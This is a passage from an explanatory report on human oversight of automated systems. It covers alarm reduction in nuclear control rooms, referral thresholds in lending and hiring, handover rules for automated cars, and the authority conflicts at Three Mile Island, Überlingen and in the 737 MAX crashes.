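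Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded. They watch the traffic continuously and rarely need the alert, which is a backup to their own judgement, so a bad one does limited damage. The finding may not apply to people who depend on an alarm to know that something has happened. Five facilities is also a small sample for this comparison, and about half of the alerts were true, a far better record than the West African system's.

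### What fewer alarms changed for professional crews

The NRC report describes an experiment on alarm reduction with 12 operators from the Loviisa nuclear power station in Finland. They worked in a full control-room simulator at Halden, Norway, that modelled a plant like their own. Each of the six crews had a reactor operator and a turbine operator. After training on the simulator's displays, each crew handled 16 disturbances, half simple and half complex, for a total of 96 trials.

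The researchers varied three features of the alarm system:

- **Processing.** Software removed no alarms, or it removed nuisance alarms (about half of the total), or it removed both nuisance and redundant alarms (about three-quarters).
- **Availability.** The removed alarms either moved to a separate low-priority screen or stayed hidden until an operator asked for them.
- **Display.** Operators saw about 1,400 alarms as tiles in fixed positions, or a smaller set of tiles with a list of messages, or alarms built into diagrams of the plant, again with a list.

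The researchers tested eight combinations of these features, and each crew worked with every combination twice, once in a simple disturbance and once in a complex one. To measure performance, the researchers compared the plant's readings with those an ideal response would have produced, and an expert scored the crews' actions. They also stopped each trial three times, blanked the screens and asked the operators what was happening and how hard they were working.

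Every crew detected the disturbances and handled them effectively. None of the three features made a significant difference to the plant's condition, even when the software removed three-quarters of the alarms. The features had modest effects on the expert's scores and on workload, but these mostly depended on how complex the disturbance was. Some of these effects are probably due to chance, because the researchers ran many statistical tests and counted any result with p below 0.1 as significant.

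The operators' opinions were much clearer. All 12 ranked the system without alarm reduction last, and ten ranked the one with the most reduction first. Ten preferred hiding alarms to showing them on a low-priority screen, which they thought could distract them or lead them to read the wrong list. Eight preferred the smaller set of tiles with a message list. They used the list to work out the order of events, but stopped using it when it grew longer than a screen.

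The researchers concluded that the crews had compensated for the differences between versions of the alarm system. When alarms piled up, operators turned to the tiles or the process diagrams, and one said he stopped using the alarms once he knew what was wrong. This explanation is reasonable, since the simulator offered plenty of other information and every version of the alarm system was well designed. The experiment is good evidence that skilled crews can cope with a well-organised flood. It is weak evidence that floods are harmless in older control rooms, because it did not test a badly designed system and, with six crews, could easily have missed a moderate effect.

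Alarm reduction may help more with noticing a second fault than with handling the first. The NRC report reviews a Japanese study in which nine crews of three used a system that coloured alarms by priority. The crews identified the first fault no faster than with an ordinary system, but noticed a second one sooner in three of four scenarios. In an EPRI test with 15 licensed operators, hiding the alarms that normally follow a trip halved the number of unrelated alarms they missed.

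An earlier study at Halden found no such benefit. Its seven crews detected 81 per cent of events early in a scenario but only 51 per cent of later ones, and removing about half of the alarms made little difference. The study changed the display and the filtering together, so its results don't show the effect of either one alone.

### Alarms that give a likelihood

An ordinary alarm has two states, on and off. A likelihood alarm has at least three, such as off, "warning" for a possible fault and "alarm" for a probable one. It can stay sensitive to weak signs of trouble without presenting them as being as urgent as strong ones.

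Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues (2012), in *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator*, tested two kinds of alarm with 60 university students. The students kept water flowing at the right level and temperature in a simple simulated process while a second screen alerted them to two possible faults. They could ignore each alert or check the indicators and make a diagnosis. Some students had two-state alarms that were right half the time. Others had three-state alarms, where "alarm" was right 90 per cent of the time and "warning" 10 per cent.

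Students with the three-state alarm scored 0.92 at telling which warnings of the first fault deserved a response, compared with 0.47 for the two-state alarm, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Much of this gap follows from the design, because the two-state alarm was right half of the time and students could not tell from it whether a given warning was correct. The diagnosis scores are more informative because all students could check the indicators by then. For the first fault, these scores were 0.97 with the three-state alarm and 0.92 with the two-state alarm. For the second fault, whose indicators were sometimes misleading, they were 0.76 and 0.66.

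With the three-state alarm, students tended not to respond to a "warning", although one in ten was real, and so checked the indicators less. Skipping the check on the first fault could also leave them without information they needed to interpret the second. *A study on trust in alarms in a nuclear power plant microworld simulation* (2015) used a very similar design and also found that undergraduates performed better and had more trust with three-state alarms. Neither study shows what licensed operators would do, and real-world alarms for rare faults are seldom right even half of the time.

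### How engineers reduce the number of alarms

For each alarm, engineers first ask what the operator should do when it sounds, how soon, and what will happen otherwise. If the operator has nothing to do, the signal should not be an alarm. EPRI's *Advanced Control Room Alarm System* (2005) recommends sending changes of status to a separate display. A valve that opened as planned, for example, belongs there. The report also recommends sending the details of equipment faults to maintenance staff, so operators learn only how a fault affects the running of the plant.

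The alarms that remain need priorities, based on how quickly the operator must act and how serious the consequences could be. Engineers usually set the priorities in advance, which works well for a single fault. In an upset, an alarm's urgency depends on what else has failed, so a fixed priority can be wrong when the operator most needs it.

Software can suppress alarms that add nothing to what the crew already know. A short delay stops a fluctuating reading from sounding the same alarm repeatedly. A "low-low" alarm can replace the "low" one before it, and one alarm can stand for several sensors that measure the same thing. The most effective rules suppress alarms for the known consequences of an event. If a pump has stopped, for instance, the crew do not need another alarm for low pressure at its outlet.

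EPRI applied these rules to alarm records from the simulators of three plants. Suppressing the expected consequences of a trip or of emergency cooling removed 47 per cent of alarm signals on average. Combining sensors removed 13 per cent, and dropping the less severe of two alarms removed 7 per cent. All the rules together removed 85 to 91 per cent of the signals after a simple manual trip. They removed only 22 to 29 per cent after a loss of outside power, largely because suppression works only for events that someone has analysed, and nobody had written rules for the electrical system. In 2003, EPRI put the starting cost of reviewing a whole plant's alarms at $200,000 to $300,000 and said that few US plants had done much of this work.

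### How many alarms are too many

The best-known industry benchmarks for the rate of alarms one operator can handle are in EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. Both are for process industries in general, such as oil refining and chemicals.

| Situation | EEMUA 191 | ISA-18.2 |
|---|---|---|
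| Normal running | Fewer than one alarm every 10 minutes is very likely to be acceptable; more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable | About 6 an hour is very likely to be acceptable; about 12 an hour is the most an operator can manage |
| After an upset | Fewer than 10 in the first 10 minutes should be manageable; more than 100 is definitely excessive | More than 10 in 10 minutes counts as a flood, and less than 1 per cent of operating time should be spent in one |

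The limit of ten alarms in ten minutes gives the operator one minute to notice each alarm, understand it and respond. The limit is based mainly on experience in working plants and on judgements about how long a response takes. No experiment has found an alarm rate at which performance suddenly collapses, and the right limit depends on how much work each alarm causes.

EPRI's two full-power trips were excessive on the EEMUA scale, with more than 120 different alarms in 10 to 12 minutes. The Loviisa crews' results suggest that such a count overstates the danger when operators have procedures and good displays. The benchmarks are based on the assumption that each alarm needs a response, but most alarms after a trip do not. The benchmarks are therefore more useful for tracking whether a plant's alarms are getting better or worse than for predicting whether a crew will fail.

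A benchmark is also a poor rule for software to enforce during an upset. EPRI describes a system that hid more and more low-priority alarms to keep the list to about one screen. It met that target, but plant operators judged that about 30 per cent of the hidden alarms should have stayed visible and that about half of the visible ones could have been hidden. The system also hid some of the unrelated alarms that the testers had inserted to represent a second fault.

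### The risk of hiding an alarm

Designers cannot foresee every accident, so a rule that usually hides harmless alarms after a trip may sometimes hide an important one. The logic on Air France 447 did similar harm by silencing the stall warning during the stall. Expected alarms can also be useful. Some of the Loviisa operators used them after a trip to confirm that equipment had worked, and did not want any alarm removed completely.

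Engineers reply that alarms can be suppressed without being deleted. The crew can keep a full list within reach, or the system can show every alarm and highlight the unusual ones. It can also report when an expected alarm fails to appear, something a crew facing hundreds of messages would probably miss. When EPRI inserted unrelated alarms into simulated events, its simple suppression rules left all of them on the main list. Most operators who saw the demonstrations agreed with which alarms the rules hid.

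This reply is convincing for alarms that the crew can review later, but weaker for the first few minutes, because the Loviisa operators were reluctant even to scroll through a list when they were busy. Operators must also suspect that an alarm is missing before they ask to see it. It is therefore safer to highlight an alarm that might require immediate action than to hide it.

Machine learning could reduce the work of writing suppression rules. Researchers have trained neural networks on a simulated pressurised water reactor to recognise the alarms that common incidents normally cause, and the networks correctly filtered out many of them. The experiment did not test whether a crew using the networks would notice more faults. A crew would also need to know when to distrust the filter. The Loviisa operators were already worried about alarm logic too complex for them to follow, and an engineer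 can explain a written rule more easily than a neural network's decision.

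## How a system decides when to hand a case to a person

An escalation hands a person control or an undecided case, whereas an alarm only draws an operator's attention to a problem. Designers must decide in advance when to escalate, and their rules mostly use four triggers: a reading or an amount passes a fixed limit, sources that should agree conflict, the system's confidence in its answer is low, or the person affected asks for a human.

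| Trigger | Aircraft | Reactor | Lending | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A limit is passed | The autopilot disconnects at an extreme bank angle | An alarm calls the operators when a reading crosses its setpoint | The loan is larger than the software may approve | An answer is too short to score |
| Sources disagree | The airspeed sensors give different speeds | One of four channels drifts away from the others | Declared income conflicts with bank records | The same answer gets a different result when reworded |
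| Confidence is low | Rarely used | Rarely used | The score is close to the cut-off | The software withholds a recommendation |
| The affected person asks | Not available to passengers | Not available to neighbours | A declined applicant requests a review | A rejected candidate requests a review |

Automated systems in aircraft and reactors hand a case to a person mainly when a reading passes a set limit or when readings disagree, because their sensors measure physical quantities that engineers can check. Lenders and employers have no instrument that shows when software has misjudged an applicant, so they rely much more on the software's confidence scores and on complaints.

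The EDPS warns against assuming that automated systems will automatically hand unusual cases to a person. Many cannot reliably detect when a case exceeds their capabilities. Even a system that detects high uncertainty will continue unless someone has built a way for it to stop and alert a person.

### Handing over control in motion

A car travelling at 130 kilometres an hour covers 36 metres every second. If its software suddenly stops steering, the driver has to look up, find the other vehicles and take the wheel while the car is already drifting. Automation also tends to disengage when conditions are difficult. The pilots of Air France 447 lost their autopilot just as their airspeed readings failed. Gaube and colleagues point out that a safe handover requires a person who already knows enough about the situation to take over.

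A staged handover has a warning, a period in which the automation keeps working while the person prepares, and a safe fallback if nobody responds. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out all three for automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake a car on roads that have a central barrier and are closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The driver may do something else while the system is on, but must be ready to respond to a "transition demand", its request that the driver take over.

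Suppose the car is travelling at the maximum permitted speed of 130 kilometres an hour and the driver does not respond. Suppose also that the car holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most the regulation normally allows for this stop. The sequence is then as follows.

| Time since the demand began | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
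| 0 seconds | Warns the driver and keeps driving | 0 metres |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the warning stronger | About 144 metres |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts to slow down, with hazard lights on | About 361 metres |
| About 19 seconds | Comes to a standstill | About 524 metres |

If the system will have to stop driving at a known point, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before that point. In this example, that means more than half a kilometre before the exit. For something unexpected, such as roadworks, the system issues the demand as soon as it detects the problem. If a crash is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

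The regulation also includes rules to keep the driver available. If the car has not detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds, it warns the driver. If the warning lasts 15 seconds, the car must issue a transition demand. A driver who unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second also triggers a demand. Any film or game on the car's own screens stops when the demand begins.

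GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a regularly updated list of amendments, describes no change to these timings up to 2025. The timings are minimum requirements for the car and do not establish that ten seconds is enough for a driver to understand the traffic. The guarantee is weakest after a severe equipment failure, when the car may begin stopping immediately and may no longer be able to meet the regulation's other requirements.

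UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, says the rules separate systems that need a "fallback user" from those that do not. A system that needs one must check that this person is ready before transferring control, and bring the car to a safe state if the person does not respond. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* records that the drafts relied more on manufacturers' safety cases and on monitoring cars in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

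An airliner in flight cannot stop, as a car usually can. A loan application can wait, so the reviewer does not need to take over within seconds. The lender has to decide which applications are worth a reviewer's time.

### When a referral is worth its cost

C. K. Chow worked out the mathematics of this choice in a 1970 paper on pattern recognition, in which a machine could reject a case instead of classifying it. Let c be the probability that the machine's decision is right, E the cost of an error and R the cost of a review. Acting on the machine's decision costs (1 − c) × E on average. If the reviewer is always right, a review costs R and nothing more, so the lender should refer the case when

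(1 − c) × E > R, which is the same as c < 1 − R ÷ E

If an error costs £500 and a review costs £25, the lender should refer every case in which the machine's confidence is below 95 per cent.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they are wrong in a fraction r of cases, a review costs R + r × E on average, and the rule becomes

c < 1 − R ÷ E − r

If the reviewer's error rate, r, is 3 per cent, the threshold falls to 92 per cent. When the machine is 94 per cent confident, automating the decision costs £30 on average. Human review would cost £25 if the reviewer were perfect, but it costs £40 with a 3 per cent error rate, so the lender should let the machine decide.

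The value of r has to be measured on the cases that reviewers receive, which are harder than average. A reviewer who errs in 3 per cent of all applications might err in 10 per cent of the referred ones, and the threshold would then be 85 per cent. An organisation that measures its reviewers on ordinary applications will therefore refer too many cases.

The two possible mistakes in lending have different costs. Suppose that a loan to someone who defaults costs the lender £500, that refusing someone who would have repaid costs it £100 in lost profit, and that a review costs £25 and is always right. Automatic approval is cheaper than a review if the risk of default is below 5 per cent, and automatic refusal is cheaper if the risk is above 75 per cent. The system sends cases between these two thresholds, called the referral band, to a person. If the lender also counted £400 of harm to a wrongly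 refused applicant, it would refuse automatically only above 95 per cent. The width of the band therefore depends on whose losses the lender counts.

All these thresholds assume that the machine's confidence is accurate, so that answers given 95 per cent confidence are right 95 per cent of the time. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, instead have experts judge a selection of the machine's outputs, and use those verdicts to set how high a score must be before an answer can go out without review. Simpler rules, which released answers that had consistently scored high, either exceeded the 5 per cent error limit or automated at most 1.3 per cent of tasks.

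### Learning to defer

A single error rate for all reviews doesn't reflect what each reviewer is good at. A loan officer who once ran a small business may judge self-employed applicants well and students badly. Learning to defer is a family of machine-learning methods that fit the referral rule to such differences. The software trains on past cases that include both the correct answer and the expert's decision, and learns which kinds of case the expert handles better than the model.

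In Chow's rule, r then varies with the case. If the officer errs on 2 per cent of self-employed applicants and 12 per cent of students, the lender should refer a self-employed applicant when the model's confidence is below 93 per cent and a student only when it is below 83 per cent. If the model is 90 per cent confident about both, the lender should send the self-employed applicant's file to the officer and let the model decide the student's.

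Early versions compared the model's confidence with an estimate of the expert's, according to *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025). Later ones trained the model to concentrate on cases the expert finds hard. Much of this work assumes that the same expert will be there after training, but banks replace staff, and a tired loan officer may not perform like the one in the training data. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists changes in experts' behaviour and availability as outside its analysis. Its method also requires training cases with known answers, which lenders lack for the applicants they declined.

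Choosing between the model and the expert can also waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows this with an artificial task in which the model is given one feature of a case and the expert another. When the answer depends on both features, even a perfect choice between their two predictions is less accurate than a prediction based on both features. In a bank, the model might have a record of an applicant's three missed payments, while the loan officer has a letter about a hospital stay in the same months. The lender needs someone to consider the two together.

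Overconfidence is harder to fix. A model can report high confidence in a kind of case that was rare in its training data, and the system then does not refer the case to a person. Suppose a lender starts to receive applications from delivery riders paid by the job, and the model reports 97 per cent confidence but is right about only 80 per cent of them. With the costs above, each automated decision on these applications costs £100 on average, against £40 for a review, yet the rule refers none of them. The lender can detect the problem by having reviewers check a random sample of confident decisions, but it has to pay for reviews that the rule does not require.

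### Tests with real reviewers

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether referring a model's least confident cases to people improves accuracy. More than 420 online participants and GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, answered questions on general knowledge, long documents and deception. The model answered 68.9 per cent correctly, and the participants' majority answers were right 49.9 per cent of the time. Referral raised accuracy to 69.3 per cent at best, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

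The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, so perfect referral could have gained at most about nine percentage points. Most of that possible gain was missed because the model was often as confident when wrong as when right. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, found a similar problem in a quiz game where 23 expert players worked with AI agents. The teams did better than either the players or the agents alone, but when a player and an agent disagreed, the agent's stated confidence was almost useless for judging which was right.

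Referral worked better in an experiment in which online participants judged whether statements were true (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*). The researchers first measured how accurate people were after seeing AI predictions of varying confidence, and used the results to work out the best policy. They then tested five policies in a second round, with a planned sample of 2,000 participants (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*). The best policy, which automated the cases in which the AI was confident and referred the rest, was significantly more accurate than automating everything.

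Results were worse when people decided the cases in which the AI was confident, even if they could see its prediction, because they trusted their own judgement too much, which is the opposite of automation bias. In the referred cases, showing the prediction made almost no difference. If the same is true in a bank, hiding the score from reviewers of referred files could remove a source of automation bias with little effect on the results.

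Referral may help less as models improve. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues used the original participants' behaviour to estimate the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, without repeating the experiment. In this estimate, the best policy still referred a substantial share of statements but was only negligibly more accurate than full automation.

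None of these participants was a loan officer or a recruiter at work. The people in the first experiment were also much less accurate than the model overall, so any referral rule could help only a little. A loan officer can phone an applicant and ask for a missing payslip, which could make referrals more useful than the experiments suggest.

### When referrals exceed the staff's time

Chow's rule treats each case separately, as if a reviewer were always free. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a day and refers 8 per cent of them. At ten minutes each, the 800 reviews take about 133 hours, so the lender needs about 20 reviewers who each spend six hours and 40 minutes a day on files.

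If referrals rise to 12 per cent and the staff stays the same, reviewers have the same 8,000 minutes for 1,200 files, or less than seven minutes each. If they spend ten minutes on each file, they leave 400 unreviewed every day. After a five-day week, the backlog is 2,000 files, or two and a half days' work, and applicants wait longer for an answer.

Hurrying reviewers also changes the referral rule. If reviews take two-thirds as long, each costs about £17 instead of £25, but reviewers probably make more mistakes. If their error rate doubles from 3 to 6 per cent, the threshold falls from 92 per cent to about 91. The lender should then let the machine decide some of the cases it used to refer, even though the machine is no more accurate.

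Referrals are likely to rise when conditions change, such as during a recession or when a new type of applicant appears, and the model is also less reliable at those times. Reviewers then have less time for each file just when their judgement matters more. Operators face the same problem in an alarm flood. A lender can prepare by training extra staff who can move to reviews at short notice, or by telling applicants that a decision will take longer. Narrowing the referral band also clears the queue, but it automates decisions that the lender had considered too uncertain to automate.

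### Withholding a recommendation in job interviews

In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) tested rules for when software that assesses interview answers should recommend advancing a candidate, recommend against it, or defer. A language model wrote 540 answers to questions for jobs in software engineering, customer support and operations. Some answers showed the required skill, some described poor practice, and some left out information needed to judge. Each version came in three wordings.

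Under the full policy, the software recommended advancing a candidate only if the answer contained positive evidence on all three criteria for a skill. It recommended against advancing the candidate if there was clear evidence of poor practice on any criterion. It deferred in all other cases, so a missing detail was not treated as proof that the candidate lacked the skill. A separate check confirmed that each passage quoted as evidence appeared in the answer. If three wordings meant the same thing but did not all receive the same recommendation, the software withheld its recommendation from all three.

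In the final test, the policy withheld a recommendation for 32 of 216 answers, or about 15 per cent. Of these, 21 lacked adequate evidence under the earlier rules, and the consistency check added the other 11. In ten of those 11, the withheld recommendation matched the reference answer. All ten came from groups in which two wordings led to "advance" and the third to a deferral.

A referral rule can be worthwhile even if most of the decisions it holds back are right. One error in the 11 decisions held back here is a rate of about 9 per cent. With the lending costs used earlier, letting those decisions through would cost about £45 each, slightly more than the £40 for a fallible reviewer. But a single disagreement is far too little evidence to set a policy on. In an earlier round of the study, 11 of the 26 recommendations that the check held back had disagreed with the reference.

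The reference answers are a bigger problem, because they came mostly from the same family of models that wrote the interview answers, and no hiring expert checked them independently. Agreement with them therefore does not show that a recommendation was right. The policy also did not clearly beat a simpler method based on scores. That method deferred more often, in 62 cases, and disagreed with the reference in 3 of its 154 recommendations, compared with 7 of 184 for the policy. An employer would also face a practical difficulty, because a real candidate gives one answer and the software would have to produce the rewordings.

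Alsayed warns that deferral alone is not effective human oversight. Someone has to be responsible for reassessing the candidate, have a way to obtain more evidence, and allow the candidate to challenge the result. Otherwise the software just moves the uncertainty to another stage of hiring. The study did not test what happens after a deferral. In a busy hiring department, a deferred candidate could easily sit in a queue until the job has gone to someone else.

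### Cases that only the applicant can escalate

A system that refers cases to a person only when its confidence is low will miss the ones it gets wrong with high confidence. Suppose an applicant's credit file contains a default by another person with the same name. The record looks unambiguous, so the model declines the loan with 99 per cent confidence. The applicant can spot the mistake at once if the lender tells them which default it counted.

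Applicants can catch errors that no confidence threshold will find, but only if they know that something went wrong. The EDPS notes that people are not always aware that an automated system has made a decision about them. Applicants also need to understand the reason for the decision and know whom to ask, and some have never heard of their legal right to a review. Suppose half of 100 wrongly declined applicants could recognise the error from the explanation they received, and a third of those asked for a review. About 17 cases would reach a person, and the other 83 refusals would stand.

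Job candidates usually get even less information. Someone whom a CV ranker placed 200th out of 400 may receive a two-line rejection, with no sign that a machine did the ranking and no way to compare their application with the 20 that the recruiter read.

A low number of complaints is poor evidence that a system makes few mistakes. People with more time, confidence or legal knowledge are more likely to complain, so complaints may not reflect who suffers most of the errors. Applicants also have little reason to challenge a loan they should not have received, so a lender will hear from them about wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals.

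## Who prevails when person and machine disagree, and what can be undone

Escalation brings a person into a decision but doesn't settle whose choice takes effect if the person and the machine disagree. Designers and regulators have to settle that in advance, because a crew with thirty seconds left has no time to debate it. They can let the person always overrule the machine, let the machine set limits that the person cannot pass, let the machine act alone, or require two people to agree.

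### Four ways to divide authority

A pilot can always overrule the autopilot. Each pilot has a button on the control wheel or sidestick that disconnects it and restores manual control at once. A warning sounds so nobody disconnects the autopilot without noticing. This arrangement works well for a machine that may fail in ways its designers did not foresee, provided the pilot notices the failure and can fly by hand.

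Flight envelope protection, such as that in an Airbus's normal law, lets the computer override pilot commands that would exceed the limits of safe flight. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the sidestick fully back without judging how close the wing is to stalling. Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft have softer limits, where the controls become heavier but a pilot who applies enough force can exceed the limit. A hard limit gives better protection if a pilot panics, but it is more dangerous when the sensors are wrong. In 2008, false sensor readings led the flight computers of a Qantas A330 to push its nose down twice during the cruise, injuring more than 100 people.

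A reactor trip is the standard example of a machine acting alone because people would be too slow. The F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system does the same. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map, and if a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It waits until almost the last moment because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would resent frequent interruptions. Pilots can override it, but it also works when a pilot has lost consciousness and can't respond to an alarm.

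Requiring two people to agree makes sense when an action could do great harm and can safely wait. A bank may require two officers to approve a large loan. If each officer, judging independently, approves 10 per cent of bad loans and refuses 10 per cent of good ones, together they will approve 1 per cent of the bad loans but refuse 19 per cent of the good ones. They will catch fewer bad loans if the second officer sees the first one's signature and looks less carefully.

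### Three Mile Island

Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor's cooling water heated up, its pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to relieve it. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor shut down automatically. These responses were normal. The relief valve should have closed five seconds later, but it stuck open and let cooling water drain out for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

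According to *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, two emergency pumps started automatically two minutes into the accident and began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later, an operator shut one pump down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The crew later began draining water from the system as well.

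The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water. They had learned in training not to let the tank fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control. The gauge was probably correct, according to Physics Today. But the level could rise while the reactor was losing water, because the open valve was at the top of the tank and steam forming in the reactor was pushing water up into the tank.

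Pressure was falling at the same time, which the crew should have recognized as a sign of a leak. They had reason to rule one out because a light on the panel suggested that the relief valve had closed, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. No instrument showed directly that the cooling water was boiling, and the crew were in the middle of the alarm flood described earlier. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," one operator said. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour and a half behind.

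The President's Commission found that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the emergency pumps running, even with the valve stuck open. Instead, the metal tubes protecting about 90 per cent of the fuel rods failed. The containment building held most of the radioactive material, and the commission expected the release to have a negligible effect on physical health.

Locking the operators out of the emergency cooling pumps would have prevented their worst mistake. But they still needed access to the rest of the plant, because the leak ended only when someone closed a backup valve, which no automatic system was going to do.

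The commission also rejected "operator error" as a sufficient explanation. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators had also interfered with the emergency pumps because the level was rising. That reactor was at only 9 per cent power and was not seriously damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in a memo that the same event at full power could uncover the core, but neither the manufacturer nor the NRC passed clear instructions to other plants, so the Three Mile Island crew had authority over the pumps but lacked the knowledge they needed to use it.

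### Überlingen

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system (TCAS or ACAS) that communicates with similar equipment on nearby aircraft and works independently of air traffic control. It first gives a traffic warning, which prompts the pilots to look out and prepare. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, a command to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew receives a command to climb and the other to descend.

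On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), gives the sequence of events to the second.

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
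|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic warning | Traffic warning |
| 43 | Controller tells the crew to descend | No instruction from the controller |
| 36 | System commands a climb as the crew begin to descend | System commands a descent, and the crew obey |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | Descending |
| 22 | Descending | System commands a faster descent |
| 13 | Descending | Crew report their descent, but the controller does not hear |
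| 8 | System commands a faster climb | Descending |

The Tupolev's co-pilot, who had no official duties on the flight, pointed out that the system's instruction was to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the first pair of commands would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. At the standard rate of 1,500 feet a minute, an aircraft that responds within five seconds climbs or descends about 775 feet in the remaining 31 seconds. This implies that, with one going up and the other going down, the two aircraft would have passed roughly 1,500 feet apart.

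The controller's plan might have worked too. The Tupolev had descended more than 1,000 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The planes collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed its collision-avoidance system. A rule for such conflicts therefore has to make every crew put the same source first, because a sensible choice by one crew can be fatal if the other crew chooses differently.

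In 2002, the rules were inconsistent about whether pilots should follow the collision-avoidance system or a controller. Training guidance from 1997 told pilots to follow the system if the two conflicted, and ICAO (2002), the United Nations' aviation agency, repeated this in a letter to member states. But ICAO's operating procedures also said that nothing in them should prevent captains from "exercising their best judgement and full authority". The Tupolev's flight manual described air traffic control and looking out of the window as the most important protection and the system as an additional aid, so the crew's choice was consistent with their own manual.

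The controller was in a poor position to help. He was alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. He could not see the commands that the system was giving the crews, and he turned back to another aircraft once he saw the Tupolev descending. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision and tried 11 times to phone him, but could not get through.

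### The rule after Überlingen

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow the system's commands whatever a controller said. Under ICAO's revised procedures, pilots must respond immediately, even against a controller's instruction, and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The exception is a command that would endanger the aircraft. Warnings about a stall, wind shear or the ground also take priority over the system's commands.

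EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 22* explains that pilots must obey the controller until the collision avoidance system issues a command, and must obey the system after that. The bulletin criticises crews who ignored the controller's instructions because of a traffic warning alone or what they saw on the traffic display.

The system has better information than the controller for the last half-minute. It recalculates the danger every second, while the controller's display in Zurich refreshed every 12 seconds. An aircraft descending at 2,000 feet a minute loses 400 feet in that time. The system's information can also be better than what the pilots see. EASA's *ACAS II* warns that some manuals could lead crews to disregard a command because they believe they can see the other aircraft. They may be looking at the wrong one, especially at night.

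Pilots still carry out the machine's command themselves. Guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, tells them to disengage the autopilot and follow the command smoothly and promptly. The rules give the machine priority, but a crew that distrusts it can still disobey. That priority therefore depends on training that convinces pilots to follow the machine even when a person on the radio tells them otherwise.

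### The Boeing 737 MAX

In two 737 MAX crashes, the pilots tried to override the automation, but their corrections did not last. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 157.

Both aircraft had a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward, which made the control column feel too light when the nose was very high. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It worked only in manual flight with the flaps up, and it relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

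According to the FAA (2020), MCAS pushed the nose down when that sensor gave a falsely high reading. The pilot could move the stabiliser back with an electric switch on the control wheel, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again. Each activation moved the stabiliser by a set amount, regardless of how far it had already moved. If each activation moved it 2.5 degrees and the pilot restored 1.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser would be 4 degrees out of place after four rounds. Eventually the pilots could not hold the nose up by pulling on the column.

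The Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed. PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* quotes Indonesia's investigators as saying that neither the flight manual nor the training mentioned it. A message meant to warn that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had bought an optional indicator. The same aircraft had malfunctioned a day earlier, and The Independent reports that a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped solve the problem. That crew survived, but the airline kept the aircraft in service.

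After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give crews a revised procedure for unwanted stabiliser movement, which involved switching off the electric motor and turning a wheel by hand. The Ethiopian crew switched the motor off but could not turn the wheel far enough against the force of the air. After the motor came back on, MCAS activated again. Instructions for overriding the system were not enough, because the override took more time and strength than the pilots had.

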